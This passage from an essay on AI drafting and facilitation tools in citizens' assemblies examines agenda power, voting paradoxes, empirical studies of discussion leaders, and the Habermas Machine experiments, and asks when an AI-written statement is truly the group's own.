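Premise 1 is true of ordinary drafting, but "the group's own" can mean either that the members authored the text or only that they controlled it. Members who tell a clerk to pick the numbers control the text at most. The argument therefore can't show that an AI draft is more the group's own than a clerk's draft would be.

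Hiring someone doesn't guarantee control over them either. Pettit recalls the slave contract of ancient Rome, in which a foreigner might accept a master in exchange for being taken to live in the city. The consent was more or less voluntary, but it didn't prevent the domination that followed. A group's unanimous vote to use an AI has the same defect, on a far smaller scale, if the members can't reverse it later.

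Delegation can also be defended. The political theorist Cristina Lafont wants citizens to be able to "own and identify with" their laws, and criticises arrangements that ask them to defer blindly to others. Mansbridge (2020), in *A Citizen-Centered Theory*, is sympathetic but replies that citizens can reasonably decide to defer to a majority or a court, even when they expect to disagree with it. Their deference isn't blind if they chose it, and it is rarely fully blind afterwards if they can still contest the results. Premise 1 therefore seems right where the members know what they are delegating, can judge the results, and can withdraw the mandate.

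Premise 2 is more doubtful. The AI drafter may be preferable in that a clerk might have a personal stake, such as an orchard. But a clerk who sat at the tables can explain why the farms got 37 units, and a bad explanation would damage the clerk's reputation. A language model will also explain the figure if asked, but its explanation may not match how the figure came about. Members also know from long experience what clerks are like, while few know the model's default or would notice if its developer replaced it with a new version between the two weekends. One model may also draft for hundreds of assemblies and bias them all in the same direction, whereas a slightly biased clerk affects only a handful of meetings.

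Organisers can reduce these differences by publishing the instructions, keeping to one version of the model, and showing members its default answer. An AI drafter set up this way would compare well with a clerk on loan from the farm ministry who refused to answer questions. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim, but a particular AI drafter may be no worse than the human the group would otherwise have hired. Whether its draft is the group's own then depends on the same three conditions that apply to a clerk's draft.

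The 27 members who passed the faulty draft had authorised a tool to write up their discussion, not to divide the water from scratch, so the mandate didn't cover what the tool did. Stilz doesn't discuss such a case, but her requirement of a robust correspondence seems to rule out defending the draft as a reasonable elaboration of what the members wanted. Although the draft kept the orchards alive, the tool would have written the same numbers if the members had wanted to sacrifice them.

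Self-determination also requires that members can judge the AI's output, even if they couldn't have written it. A member who couldn't work out how much water an orchard needs can still ask what the figure assumes, check it with an agronomist and compare it with what the people at her table wanted. She needs the inputs and an afternoon to do this, because in the ten minutes before a vote she could judge little beyond the style.

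**Whether members could withdraw the mandate.** Pettit briefly considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens might wish, much like Lovett and Zuehl's legislative algorithm. He doubts that it could keep up as people's circumstances and interests changed. Even if it could, people would need some way to question it and decide whether to keep it. Otherwise, later generations would be subject to the will of those who installed it. The assembly faces this problem within weeks, because it disbands after the second weekend while its plan remains in force, perhaps along with an AI system that adjusts the rations as the reservoir falls. Mansbridge notes an important difference between deference that today's citizens choose and deference that earlier citizens chose for them. If the members give an AI system a mandate that outlasts the assembly, they should also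 name who can end it, such as the district council or a new panel.

### Contesting and reopening a decision

Citizens can control a government by choosing who holds office or by contesting what officials do. Pettit thinks a democracy needs both. He says contestation can work "on standby", meaning that people's readiness to protest can be enough without an actual protest. The same should hold for AI summaries. Most members will never challenge one, but an organiser has a reason to check it carefully if they know that any member could.

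On Lafont's view, as Mansbridge reports it, citizens who lose a vote can still see themselves as equal members if they can contest a law they can't reasonably accept and ask for either proper reasons or a change. Mansbridge thinks the opportunity to contest a law provides only partial legitimacy by itself, because people may have it and still not see themselves as equals. By that standard, a complaints form that nobody trusts adds only a little legitimacy.

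The water assembly could give any six members the right to halt the final vote until someone has checked a disputed figure against the table discussions. It could also let a majority discard the draft and write another without AI. The adopted plan could lapse at the end of the season unless a new panel renewed it. But if any three residents could suspend the plan at any time, farmers wouldn't know what to plant, and a small group could hold out for better terms than everyone else. Pettit rules out this kind of special control because he thinks someone who demands more control over the state than others have is seeking to dominate them.

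### A rule that anyone can recompute

People can contest a decision only if they can find out what went wrong. On an online forum with thousands of submitted arguments, each voter reads a short list of them. If a trained model picks the list, a voter who suspects that the list neglects her side cannot prove it. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) proposes that in binding votes a published rule should pick the arguments instead, so that any participant can recompute the list from public records.

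Syed and colleagues' rule scores an argument by its own endorsements and those of the arguments directly linked to it. A link marks one argument as rebutting or reinforcing another, and each voter can adjust how much the links count. They set seven criteria for such a rule. It must give the same result every time, use evidence that participants can retrieve, ignore who wrote an argument, and not interpret the text. Participants must be able to reproduce a selection, contest it and change the settings.

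To measure how much these restrictions reduce the range of reasons voters see, Syed and colleagues ran about 17,000 simulations in which artificial agents wrote, endorsed and voted on arguments about two propositions. They measured coverage, the share of the reasons in circulation at the time of a vote that appeared in the voter's list. They compared the published rule with a procedure that has data on which reasons each argument contains and keeps adding whichever argument contributes most. The published rule's coverage was about three percentage points lower (0.035 ± 0.013 in their abstract, 0.031 ± 0.014 in their list of contributions). Voters missed far more, about 16 points, because some arguments arrived only after they had voted.

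The comparison procedure doesn't always find the best possible list, so the true gap may be a little larger. When every simulated author gave proper reasons, a random list covered just as many, so the small gap doesn't show that the rule selects arguments well. Compared with a random list, the rule did place new reasons earlier, pick arguments with 3.3 times as much endorsement, and cover more reasons once a realistic share of submissions contained none. But when a coalition flooded the forum with arguments that all gave the same reason, the rule's coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34, or to 0.44 if it adjusted for the number of authors.

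Experiments with simulated agents can't show whether real voters would check their lists, but few would need to, because one voter with a laptop could expose a fault on everyone's behalf.

Syed and colleagues would let a language model label the reasons in an argument when someone submits it, because the author can see and correct the label, but they would not let a model choose what voters read. They accept evidence that an AI-written statement can express more common ground than a human mediator's, but object that nobody can reconstruct how the model arrived at the statement. They compare this to a vote count that is accurate but impossible to audit.

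A critic could reply that nobody can recompute a human mediator's output either. This seems right, and it suggests that recomputability suits some tasks better than others. A simple public rule can select arguments nearly as well as any other method, so there is little reason to accept a method that people can't recompute. But no comparable rule exists for drafting a rationing plan, and requiring recomputability there would rule out human drafters as well as AI ones.

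### Whether the group could still decide without AI

A right to dismiss the AI is of little use to a group that can no longer manage without it. For example, a committee's rules may let members switch off an AI system that has drafted every decision for five years. But if none of them has ever had to merge six conflicting positions into one text, they may struggle to reach a decision without the system.

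Chwalisz and colleagues worry that AI could weaken such abilities, which they call "deliberative muscles" because people keep them only through use. They identify seven and, for each, distinguish uses of AI that replace the ability from uses that support it.

| Capacity | What it involves | AI replaces it by | AI supports it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Examining one's own values and beliefs | Inferring a member's position from demographic data | Asking members to set out their values |
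| Reasoning | Weighing evidence and expertise | Presenting ready-made conclusions | Turning dense briefings into audio or video |
| Dialogue | Listening, responding and giving reasons | Writing a member's contribution | Translating and captioning live |
| Vulnerability | Sharing feelings and tolerating conflict | Softening harsh language | Pointing out an objection the group has passed over |
| Collaboration | Moving from individual views to a shared judgement | Telling the group what it said | Offering a first summary for the group to revise |
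| Imagination | Picturing alternatives concretely | Supplying the future to discuss | Finding precedents |
| Facilitation | Guiding a small group fairly | Deciding who speaks and for how long | Privately coaching new facilitators |

The distinction between complementary and competitive tools comes from the scientist David Krakauer. A tool is complementary if people keep an ability after the tool is gone, as they keep their arithmetic after training with an abacus, and competitive if the ability declines. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that many technologies have not been tested this way, so they have to reason deductively about whether a tool is likely to be complementary or competitive. They cite early research on how AI affects individuals' reasoning and critical thinking, but call the evidence "not yet fully established". The table is therefore best read as a set of predictions about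 groups.

Some of the predictions are debatable. Chwalisz and colleagues list software that filters members' questions to experts among the uses that support reasoning, but elsewhere they say a filtered question list has a real drawback that may be worth accepting. The Finnish members who complained that AI had made their questions too general would probably stress the drawback. A tool can also weaken one ability while making room for another. Chwalisz and colleagues concede this with the example of a calculator, which competes with mental arithmetic but frees people for harder mathematics.

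The danger also depends on how long a group lasts. Two weekends with a drafting tool are unlikely to ruin anyone's ability to compromise, although the members would miss a chance to practise. A standing committee is at greater risk, and so are professional facilitators, who might use the same software at dozens of assemblies. If facilitators forget how to sort thirty cards by hand, even a newly chosen assembly may have to rely on AI, because nobody will be able to help it work without the software.

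One reply is that without AI, some people would exercise none of these abilities. A member who is hard of hearing, or who speaks little of the majority's language, can't practise dialogue if she can't follow the discussion. Live captions and translation let her answer other people's reasons and have them answer hers. An assembly that excluded her to stay independent of software would be protecting the abilities of people who already found it easy to speak.

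Under a strict application of Krakauer's test, the captions oddly look like a competitive tool, because she can't take part if they fail. Chwalisz and colleagues avoid this result by also considering what work the tool takes over. They argue that translation and captioning remove no deliberative work that would help a participant grow, whereas an AI system that composed her arguments would do the work she came to do. The group still depends on the captions, as it would on a human interpreter. To keep that dependence from giving the supplier power over it, the group can have an interpreter on call or a second supplier, so that the members can dismiss the first supplier without losing her participation.

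## How the person running a discussion can shape its outcome

Even a group that can dismiss its facilitator depends on one during the discussion. Somebody has to decide which options go on the list, in what order members consider them, how to word the motions and which voting method to use. Agenda power is the ability to affect an outcome through these choices. A facilitator can use it without arguing for anything or changing anybody's mind, so members who watch only for biased remarks will miss it.

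### Three orders, three winners

Suppose the water authority finds another 5 units of water, and the 30 members must give all of it to one user. Ten members rank households first, then farms, then industry. Ten rank farms first, then industry, then households. The other ten rank industry first, then households, then farms.

Households beat farms by 20 votes to 10, farms beat industry by 20 to 10, and industry beats households by 20 to 10. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century.

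Groups often choose among several options by voting on two of them, then putting the winner against the next option. In this assembly, the order of the votes determines the result.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households against farms | Households | Households against industry | Industry |
| Farms against industry | Farms | Farms against households | Households |
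| Industry against households | Industry | Industry against farms | Farms |

The option introduced last wins, so a facilitator who wants the farms to have the water only needs to suggest that the group deal with industry and households first.

Members who see this coming can vote tactically, but a facilitator who expects them to can still produce any of the three results by choosing the order. If industry enters last, everyone can work out that households would lose to it and farms would beat it. The first vote, between households and farms, is then in effect a choice between industry and farms. Of the 30 members, 20 prefer farms, so the farms get the water.

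Leaving an option off the ballot works just as well. Without industry, households win; without households, farms win; and without farms, industry wins. Levine and Plott, in *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, note that groups often narrow their options before voting, sometimes by common consent and sometimes because the chairman does it for them. An AI tool that shortens a long list of proposals can influence the outcome in the same way, and members may find a missing proposal harder to notice than a strange voting order.

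A chair can choose the winner by order alone only if the group's majority preferences form a circle. If six of the ten members who put farms first moved households ahead of industry, households would beat industry by 16 to 14 and still beat farms by 20 to 10. Households would then win in any order, although the chair could still prevent this by leaving households off the ballot. A discussion that changes a few second choices can therefore create or remove much of a chair's power.

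*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club's vote on the number and types of its aircraft. The researchers, who were members of the club, concluded that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they did not know how wide the range of those circumstances was.

The best place on an agenda also depends on the procedure. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, by Fischbacher and Schudy, reports a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on proposals one at a time, knowing all of them in advance. Members traded votes, and their coalitions favoured the early proposals, whereas in the water example the last position was best. Chairs who controlled the sequence arranged it in their own favour. The other members did little to punish them, because chairs returned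 support more often than ordinary members did.

Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, found in experiments that someone who designs a group's subcommittees, chairs and voting rules can move the group's decisions towards the designer's own preferences while participants consider the process fair. If an assembly rates its AI facilitator as fair, that is therefore little evidence about whether the facilitator used the agenda to favour one side.

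### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

A facilitator may also get opposite results from the same opinions by choosing what the group votes on. Suppose the water members agree to cut industry to 8 units if two things are true: the orchards will die without more water, and the factories can run on 8 units. If either is false, they will keep the equal cut. Their opinions divide as follows.

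| Members | Will the orchards die without more water? | Can the factories run on 8 units? | Cut industry to 8 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ten | Yes | No | No |
| Ten | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, by 20 to 10 | Yes, by 20 to 10 | No, by 20 to 10 |

If the facilitator calls a vote on each reason, both pass, and by the members' own agreement industry drops to 8 units, but the cut fails if the facilitator calls a single vote on it instead. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it can arise even when no member makes a mistake in reasoning.

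A cleverer voting rule won't always solve the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit prove that it is an instance of a general impossibility: roughly, no procedure can accept every consistent combination of individual opinions, count all members equally, treat all propositions alike, and always give complete and consistent answers to linked questions. A group can avoid the impossibility by dropping one of these demands. Voting only on the reasons, for example, treats the conclusion differently from the other propositions.

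List and Pettit include committees that make appointments or award contracts on criteria set by an outside authority among the groups that need to combine linked judgements. There is a good case for such a committee to vote on the reasons, because a rejected candidate can then check them against the criteria. The choice is harder for the water assembly. Voting on the reasons imposes a cut that 20 of the 30 members reject. If the assembly votes on the conclusion instead, it cannot explain its decision to the fruit growers, because a majority accepts that the orchards will die and a majority accepts that the factories could spare the water.

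Either method is defensible if the members choose it before anyone counts opinions. A facilitator who has already heard the discussion at each table can work out what result each method would give, then propose the one that gives the result they prefer.

An AI drafting tool can make the same choice without anyone intending it to. If asked for a reasoned recommendation, it might write that most members expect the orchards to die, that most think the factories can run on 8 units, and that the assembly therefore recommends cutting industry to 8. Its account of the reasons would be accurate and its logic sound, but two thirds of the members would oppose the recommendation. If asked which plan most members prefer, it could correctly name the equal cut. The person who writes the instruction therefore determines the result, possibly without realising there was a choice to make.

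### Discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

These examples show what a facilitator could do. To measure how much influence real facilitators have, researchers need many groups that discuss the same questions under different facilitators. They must also assign facilitators to groups at random, or a facilitator's results might only reflect the sort of people who came.

In *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the coast of central Africa. Citizens met across the country to discuss how to use oil revenue. The 41 discussion leaders were randomly assigned to meetings, and 148 groups answered twelve questions.

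On many of the questions, who led a group accounted for over a third of the variation in the groups' answers. That share would have been 100% if answers had differed only between groups with different leaders, and zero if the average answer had been the same for every leader.

Such shares can exaggerate leaders' influence, because each leader ran only three or four meetings on average, and a few meetings can resemble one another by chance. With 41 leaders and 148 groups, an unadjusted calculation would attribute about 27 per cent of the variation to leaders even if they had no effect. The statistical tests are more convincing. After allowing for differences between places, Humphreys and colleagues still found leader effects on nine of the twelve questions at the 10 per cent significance level, when chance alone would have produced about one. Seven of the effects were also significant at the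 5 per cent level.

Leaders can apparently affect a group without pushing their opinions or wanting a particular result. On two issues, the leader's gender made a clear difference to the answers, and on two others the leader's age did.

Humphreys and colleagues also tried to find out whether groups moved towards their leaders' opinions. They knew the opinions of only 19 of the 41 leaders and had recorded them after the meetings, so if a leader and a group agreed, either could have persuaded the other. They consider one version of the explanation that the group persuaded the leader, in which people respond to a leader's age or gender and the leader then adopts the group's position. They call it convoluted but accept that they can't yet rule it out.

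It is also unclear how far the participants changed their minds. The leaders ran the discussions and reported the results, so if a leader reported a conclusion that the participants didn't hold, the leader could have misrepresented them or they could have kept their real opinions to themselves. Surveys found no significant overall shift in participants' private views on any question except the tax rate, where the average preference fell from 16 to 11 per cent. Opposite shifts under different leaders could have cancelled out in the overall figures, and Humphreys and colleagues add that people may have repeated earlier answers to seem consistent.

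The most important limit is that every group had a leader. A bias shared by all 41 leaders would have affected every meeting without producing any differences between them. Variation between leaders therefore shows only the minimum influence they had, and Humphreys and colleagues say that they cannot assess the total. This problem is extreme in an assembly that uses the same AI model at every table, because the model could push all five tables towards 37 units for the farms and comparing the tables would show nothing unusual.

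### Facilitators in Tanzania

A later experiment on a similar subject, reported in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020), found no evidence that facilitators influenced the result. In April 2015, the researchers brought 370 people from a nationally representative sample to Dar es Salaam for two days to discuss policy on Tanzania's natural gas discoveries, which were worth roughly fifteen times the country's annual GDP. The participants met in 25 groups of about 15 and questioned experts between discussions. Other people in the sample watched the same half-hour video about the gas as the participants but did not attend, so the researchers could separate the effect of discussion from that of information.

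Discussion increased support for exporting the gas, rather than using it for cheap energy at home, by about 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary). It reduced support for distributing the revenue as cash by about 0.29. The video alone had no significant effect on either.

But participants did not move towards their facilitators' views. For each point higher a facilitator started on the researchers' index of opinion, their participants ended about 0.02 points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.05 points. This estimate is precise enough to rule out a large effect.

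Sandefur and colleagues also collected reports on each group's discussion from its facilitator and from an independent note-taker, to check whether groups had said what the facilitator wanted to hear and whether facilitators had distorted what groups said. They found neither. One set of reports did have a significant negative relationship with facilitators' views, meaning that the more a facilitator favoured a policy, the less favourable the reported discussion was. This result is hard to interpret because the working paper's text describes it as showing no relationship, and the text and the labels are inconsistent about who wrote those reports. *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (2022), the journal version of the study, also finds no evidence of facilitator effects.

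Discussion leaders had different jobs in the two studies. In Tanzania, facilitators were carefully trained and supervised, and were told to remain mostly passive. They encouraged people to speak but did not give opinions. Their groups did not have to vote or reach a consensus, and participants answered the final questions privately by phone in the weeks after the event, not through a facilitator. In São Tomé, each group produced answers that its leader reported.

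The two research teams also looked for different kinds of influence. In São Tomé, researchers could compare all of one leader's meetings with all of another's, which would reveal any lasting difference between leaders, whatever its cause. Tanzanian facilitators ran only one session on each topic, so Sandefur and colleagues mainly tested whether participants moved towards the facilitator's stated opinion. That test would miss a facilitator whose manner made everybody more cautious, whatever she thought about gas. Such an effect could have appeared as a difference between the discussion groups, but those differences were not significant overall.

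The most likely explanation is that leaders affect a group's recorded answer much more than its members' private opinions, which would make the two results compatible. In São Tomé, too, the large effects were in the groups' answers, and there was little sign of a general change in private views. This explanation is still a conjecture, because neither study varied the facilitator's role separately from the way the group gave its answer.

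If the conjecture is right, the Tanzanian design only partly protects assemblies. They can train facilitators, forbid them to give opinions and let members vote in secret. But an assembly has to produce recommendations, not just collect private opinions, so somebody must turn what 30 people said into one text.

### Who writes the recommendations

Assemblies differ in how much of that text their members write. The Finnish members came fairly close to starting from a blank page, since ChatGPT only sorted the recommendations they had drafted.

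In Ireland, the chair of a national assembly and a secretariat of civil servants draft proposed recommendations from summaries of the sessions. The members then discuss, refine and vote on the recommendations. Ní Shúilleabháin (2026) describes the chair's role in *Reflections from the Chair*, drawing on her experience of leading the assembly on biodiversity loss, which had 99 members and met between May 2022 and January 2023.

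The chair also oversees the programme, makes sure the briefings and experts are impartial, and has a casting vote, which Ní Shúilleabháin never had to use. "A lot of power comes with the role," she writes. Members have some power too. They elect a steering group to deal with the chair, and her assembly added a session on the rights of nature because members asked for it. Her account shows where a chair can influence the text, but it doesn't compare the first drafts with the final recommendations, so it can't show how much the members changed the drafts.

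The French Citizens' Convention for Climate gave professionals an even larger part in the drafting. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, worked from October 2019 to June 2020 on how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030. President Macron promised to put their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, parliament or the government. In return, he asked for bills that were ready to implement. Most people can't write a bill, so the members had to depend on lawyers.

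Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues were among a team of 30 researchers who observed the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which they describe in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022). Between sessions, facilitators compiled the members' proposals, a technical group assessed them, and a legal group rewrote them in legal language. The members revised these versions at the next session.

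The researchers saw some experts exceed their role by pushing for certain measures or dismissing others. Facilitators sometimes intervened to make sure that the members' views prevailed. Some measures on buildings strongly reflected expert opinion, while a proposal to lower the motorway speed limit was far from what most experts had suggested. In a survey at the final session, members were much more likely to credit the legal and technical experts with clarifying the members' intentions than with proposing measures the members hadn't thought of. But only 63 members answered, and people may forget where an idea came from.

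The organisers also had considerable power over the agenda. A governance committee divided the work into five themes, all about how people use energy, so the supply of energy, including nuclear power, went largely undiscussed. The members heard the voting rules only a few hours before the final votes. They had to vote on 44 blocks of up to 13 measures each, so anyone who disliked one measure had to accept it or reject the whole block. Forty-three blocks passed, all but one with at least 85 per cent approval. Giraudet and colleagues think voting by block helped produce these high figures.

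Bundling measures into a single vote can even reverse a result. Suppose each group of ten in the water assembly badly wants a different one of three measures and mildly dislikes the other two. Every measure would fail by 20 to 10 if the assembly voted on them separately. But all three could pass by 30 to 0 as a package, because every member may accept two small losses for one large gain.

Members can also use agenda power. When the French convention began, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the carbon tax. At the second session, a few members angrily interrupted a panel of economists discussing the tax, and the subject never came up again. In the final votes, 57 per cent of those taking part supported waiting five years before discussing any increase. Giraudet and colleagues treat this as evidence of the members' independence, since the organisers had planned a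 separate group on the tax. But a few members had also ended the discussion for everyone else, without help from any facilitator.

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that outside contributions were essential but that the members "retain full responsibility" for the result. They have good evidence that the members could resist the organisers. The members dropped the carbon tax and refused to send their technical measures to a referendum, although prominent organisers favoured one. This supports the claim that the members had a good deal of control over the process, but it is weaker evidence that they authored the details. Each member had actively helped to draw up only about a fifth of the measures, those from their own thematic group. The members may have contributed little beyond the original idea to a clause that a lawyer wrote and they passed in a block of 13.

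### What to compare an AI facilitator with

Whether an AI facilitator has too much influence depends partly on what one compares it with. There is some case for comparing it with what human facilitators already do, with a group that has no facilitator, or with an ideal of no influence.

An organiser choosing between an AI facilitator and a human one should compare the AI with the best human facilitation the assembly could realistically obtain. It makes no sense to reject an AI system because it slightly affects the result and then hire a person who affects it more. But human practice includes both the leaders in São Tomé and the trained, passive facilitators in Tanzania, and a supplier could make almost any product look good by comparing it with a badly run meeting.

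It should also cover the whole assembly, not just one table. Suppose five human facilitators each shift their table's preferred figure for the farms by 3 units, and each is equally likely to shift it up or down. Much of the effect cancels out when the assembly averages the five figures. An AI model that shifts every table up by 2 units has less effect at each table, but it raises the average by 2. The human facilitators would move the average by more than that only if all five pushed in the same direction, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening.

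Steering is a shift in the content of a group's decision, in a particular direction, caused by the facilitator. A group without a facilitator is a better comparison for measuring it than a group with a human facilitator. Comparing an AI with a human shows only the difference between their effects, which is zero if both raise the farms' share by 4 units. The São Tomé study could not measure the leaders' total effect for this reason, but experiments on AI facilitators can avoid the problem by letting some groups run themselves.

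A group's decision without a facilitator may not reflect what its members want. The most confident speakers may take over, as a few people did on the carbon tax. If a facilitator encourages a quiet farmer to explain what will happen to the orchards, and the others then vote for more irrigation, the facilitator has changed the result by helping members hear one another's reasons. Comparing decisions made with and without a facilitator can measure such a change, but it can't determine whether the change made the decision more or less the group's own.

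Taken literally, the ideal of a facilitator with no influence on the outcome is impossible to meet. If one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, the order of voting determines which option wins. When the majority's views on the reasons conflict with its view on the conclusion, the group must give priority to one or the other. The ideal is still attractive because it treats a bias as a fault even if every facilitator shares it. If most human facilitators favour articulate people, an AI system trained to imitate them could match existing practice perfectly and still treat other members unfairly.

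A more realistic ideal is to limit anyone's power to steer the result, without trying to remove every effect on it. The water members could draw lots for the order in which they vote. The order would still decide who gets the extra 5 units, but nobody could use it to favour the farms. Where a lottery makes no sense, as in drafting, the members can at least know what choices the facilitator has made and have time to change them. Ní Shúilleabháin similarly asks a chair to lead without "unduly" influencing the outcome, which allows for some influence.

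Good human practice is therefore the right baseline for deciding whether to use an AI facilitator, because the assembly would otherwise have a good human facilitator. But meeting that baseline doesn't make the decision the group's own. Suppose the members would have given the farms 35 units without any steering, a good human facilitator would have steered them to 38, and the AI steers them to 37. The AI is the better choice, but the farms still get two more units than the members would have chosen for themselves.

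## Whether approving an AI-written statement makes it the group's own

The members' final vote answers worries about steering in some cases, but not all. If they dislike 38 units for the farms, they can reject the plan, so if they pass it, it seems to become theirs, whoever chose the figure. Committees also often adopt other people's wording and still make their own decisions. But approval can't always be enough, because 27 of the 30 members approved the faulty draft, which owed nothing to their discussion.

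Much of the evidence on what approval is worth comes from the Habermas Machine, which its developers trained to write statements a group will approve.

### From five opinions to one statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, presented the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes:

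1. Each member privately wrote an opinion, usually a position with a reason for it.
2. A language model read all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates.
4. The system combined the predicted rankings by a voting rule called the Schulze method and kept the winner. It repeated this process to produce several statements.
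5. The members ranked these statements themselves, and the same rule picked a winner from their real rankings.
6. Each member privately wrote a critique of the winner. The system wrote revised statements in response, and the members ranked those too.
7. The members chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method compares statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other one wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method considers their size. Suppose seven people prefer A to B by 5 to 2, B to C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. A beats B and B beats C with 5 votes each, while C beats A with only 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because the only chain of wins from B to A includes C's 4-vote win. If the language model writes the same idea in five ways, the near-copies don't split its vote.

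A wrong prediction can change which statement wins. Suppose five members of the water assembly use the system and it writes three candidate statements. "Equal" cuts everyone's water by 30 per cent. "Orchards" gives the farms enough to save the trees and takes the difference from industry. "Homes" protects households and makes farms and industry share the cut.

| Member | Real ranking | Predicted ranking |
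|---|---|---|
| Factory worker | Equal, Homes, Orchards | Equal, Homes, Orchards |
| Pensioner | Homes, Equal, Orchards | Homes, Equal, Orchards |
| Fruit grower | Orchards, Equal, Homes | Orchards, Equal, Homes |
| Dairy farmer | Orchards, Equal, Homes | Orchards, Equal, Homes |
| Teacher | Equal, Orchards, Homes | Orchards, Equal, Homes |

The teacher wrote that everyone should take the same cut, although losing the orchards would break her heart. The second model gives too much weight to her regret. In the real rankings, Equal beats Orchards by 3 to 2 and Homes by 4 to 1. In the predicted rankings, Orchards beats both of the others by 3 to 2, so the group sees Orchards.

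The teacher could object in her critique, and Equal might still appear among the other statements the group sees. But the same model selects all of them, so it could make the same mistake about her each time. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest letting participants see and correct how the system interpreted their preferences. That would help the teacher if she were given time to do so.

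### The experiments of 2023

More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the research behind the 2024 article. To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each as mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but they received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay for writing statements that the group preferred. The other members compared the mediator's statement with the machine's, and preferred the machine's in 56 per cent of comparisons and the mediator's in 44.

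The AI's statements were longer than the human's, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. Participants still agreed more with the AI's statements after the researchers accounted for length. A separate panel of judges rated the AI's statements as clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. This comparison left out the critiques, so neither the human nor the AI could revise their statements.

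Participants in the ordinary procedure knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements. The article's main text doesn't make clear whether participants who compared AI and human statements knew which was which. If they did, their opinion of machines could have widened or narrowed the gap. The result is also dated, because the system ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. It shows that an early system could slightly outperform trained amateurs, but not how a current one would compare with a professional.

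Groups were less divided afterwards. On average, the majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points. It didn't change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. In an exploratory analysis, human mediators brought groups together to a similar degree when the group preferred the human mediator's statement to the AI's. The quality of the shared statement may therefore matter more than whether a person or an AI wrote it.

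To see how much weight minorities received, the researchers placed each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree" and estimated how far each side had pulled the statement towards its own position. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, rising to 0.36 after the critiques. The critiques therefore gave dissenters some influence over which way the text leaned, though this measure can't show whether the text included their reasons.

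The researchers repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. The assembly met online for three one-hour sessions in spring 2023 and considered nine questions, without the usual experts or fact-finding. Approval was about as high as before, and the groups again became less divided. On five questions there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent. The researchers found no significant evidence that any slant in the AI's statements had caused such shifts.

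There is less evidence from practical use. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues cite promising early results from a similar tool for improving Community Notes, which users of the social network X write to add context to posts. They also discuss using AI mediation to negotiate party platforms and international agreements, but only as possibilities.

### Four things approval can mean

A member prefers a text if she ranks it above the alternatives, even if she dislikes them all. She accepts it if she lets it stand as the group's position, perhaps because the vote was fair or because she wants the meeting to end. She endorses it on reflection if she still approves after considering what it says, what the group could have said instead and where the text came from. The members author it together if their shared intentions determine what it says.

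A text can have some of these without the others. A committee that bargains over every clause may author a report that all its members would rank below an outsider's draft. The 27 members who passed the faulty draft accepted it and may well have liked it, but they didn't author its figures.

The 2024 study measured preference best.

| Relation to the text | Evidence in the 2024 study | What remains open |
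|---|---|---|
| Preferring | Members ranked the statements | Whether they would have preferred a text they never saw |
| Accepting | Very little, because no real decision depended on the statements | Whether they would have let the text bind them |
| Endorsing on reflection | Members rated how far they personally agreed, soon after reading | Whether their agreement would have survived a night's sleep or an argument |
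| Authoring | Members preferred revisions that drew on their critiques | How much of the remaining content came from their opinions |

The evidence on authorship comes from an experiment with 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system wrote some of the new statements without using them. Members ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, so the critiques must have changed the text in ways they liked. This is better evidence of authorship than any approval rating. But the system had the members' opinions in all seven evaluation experiments that the article describes. A statement based on the question alone might have won nearly as much approval, as the model's default did in the water assembly.

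Participants also said their views hadn't changed in 60 per cent of cases, yet in 67 per cent they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. If everyone answered both questions, then in at least a quarter of cases participants apparently thought the AI had expressed their unchanged view better than they had. The AI may have helped them as a good speechwriter would, but the result may also show how easily people see their own views in fluent writing.

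Approval is especially weak evidence of authorship here because the developers trained the system on earlier participants' preferences. The writing model learned from statements those participants had rated highly, and the predicting model learned from their rankings. Such a system can produce a statement that a group approves whether or not the substance came from the group.

A statement can also win approval because it contains very little. All 30 residents could endorse a statement that the district should share its water fairly and protect those who depend on it. But that statement wouldn't allocate any water, so whoever turned it into figures would make the decision. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that aiming for endorsement in much larger groups could produce short, bland statements, although those in the 2024 study were informative.

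### Whether finding agreement is deliberation

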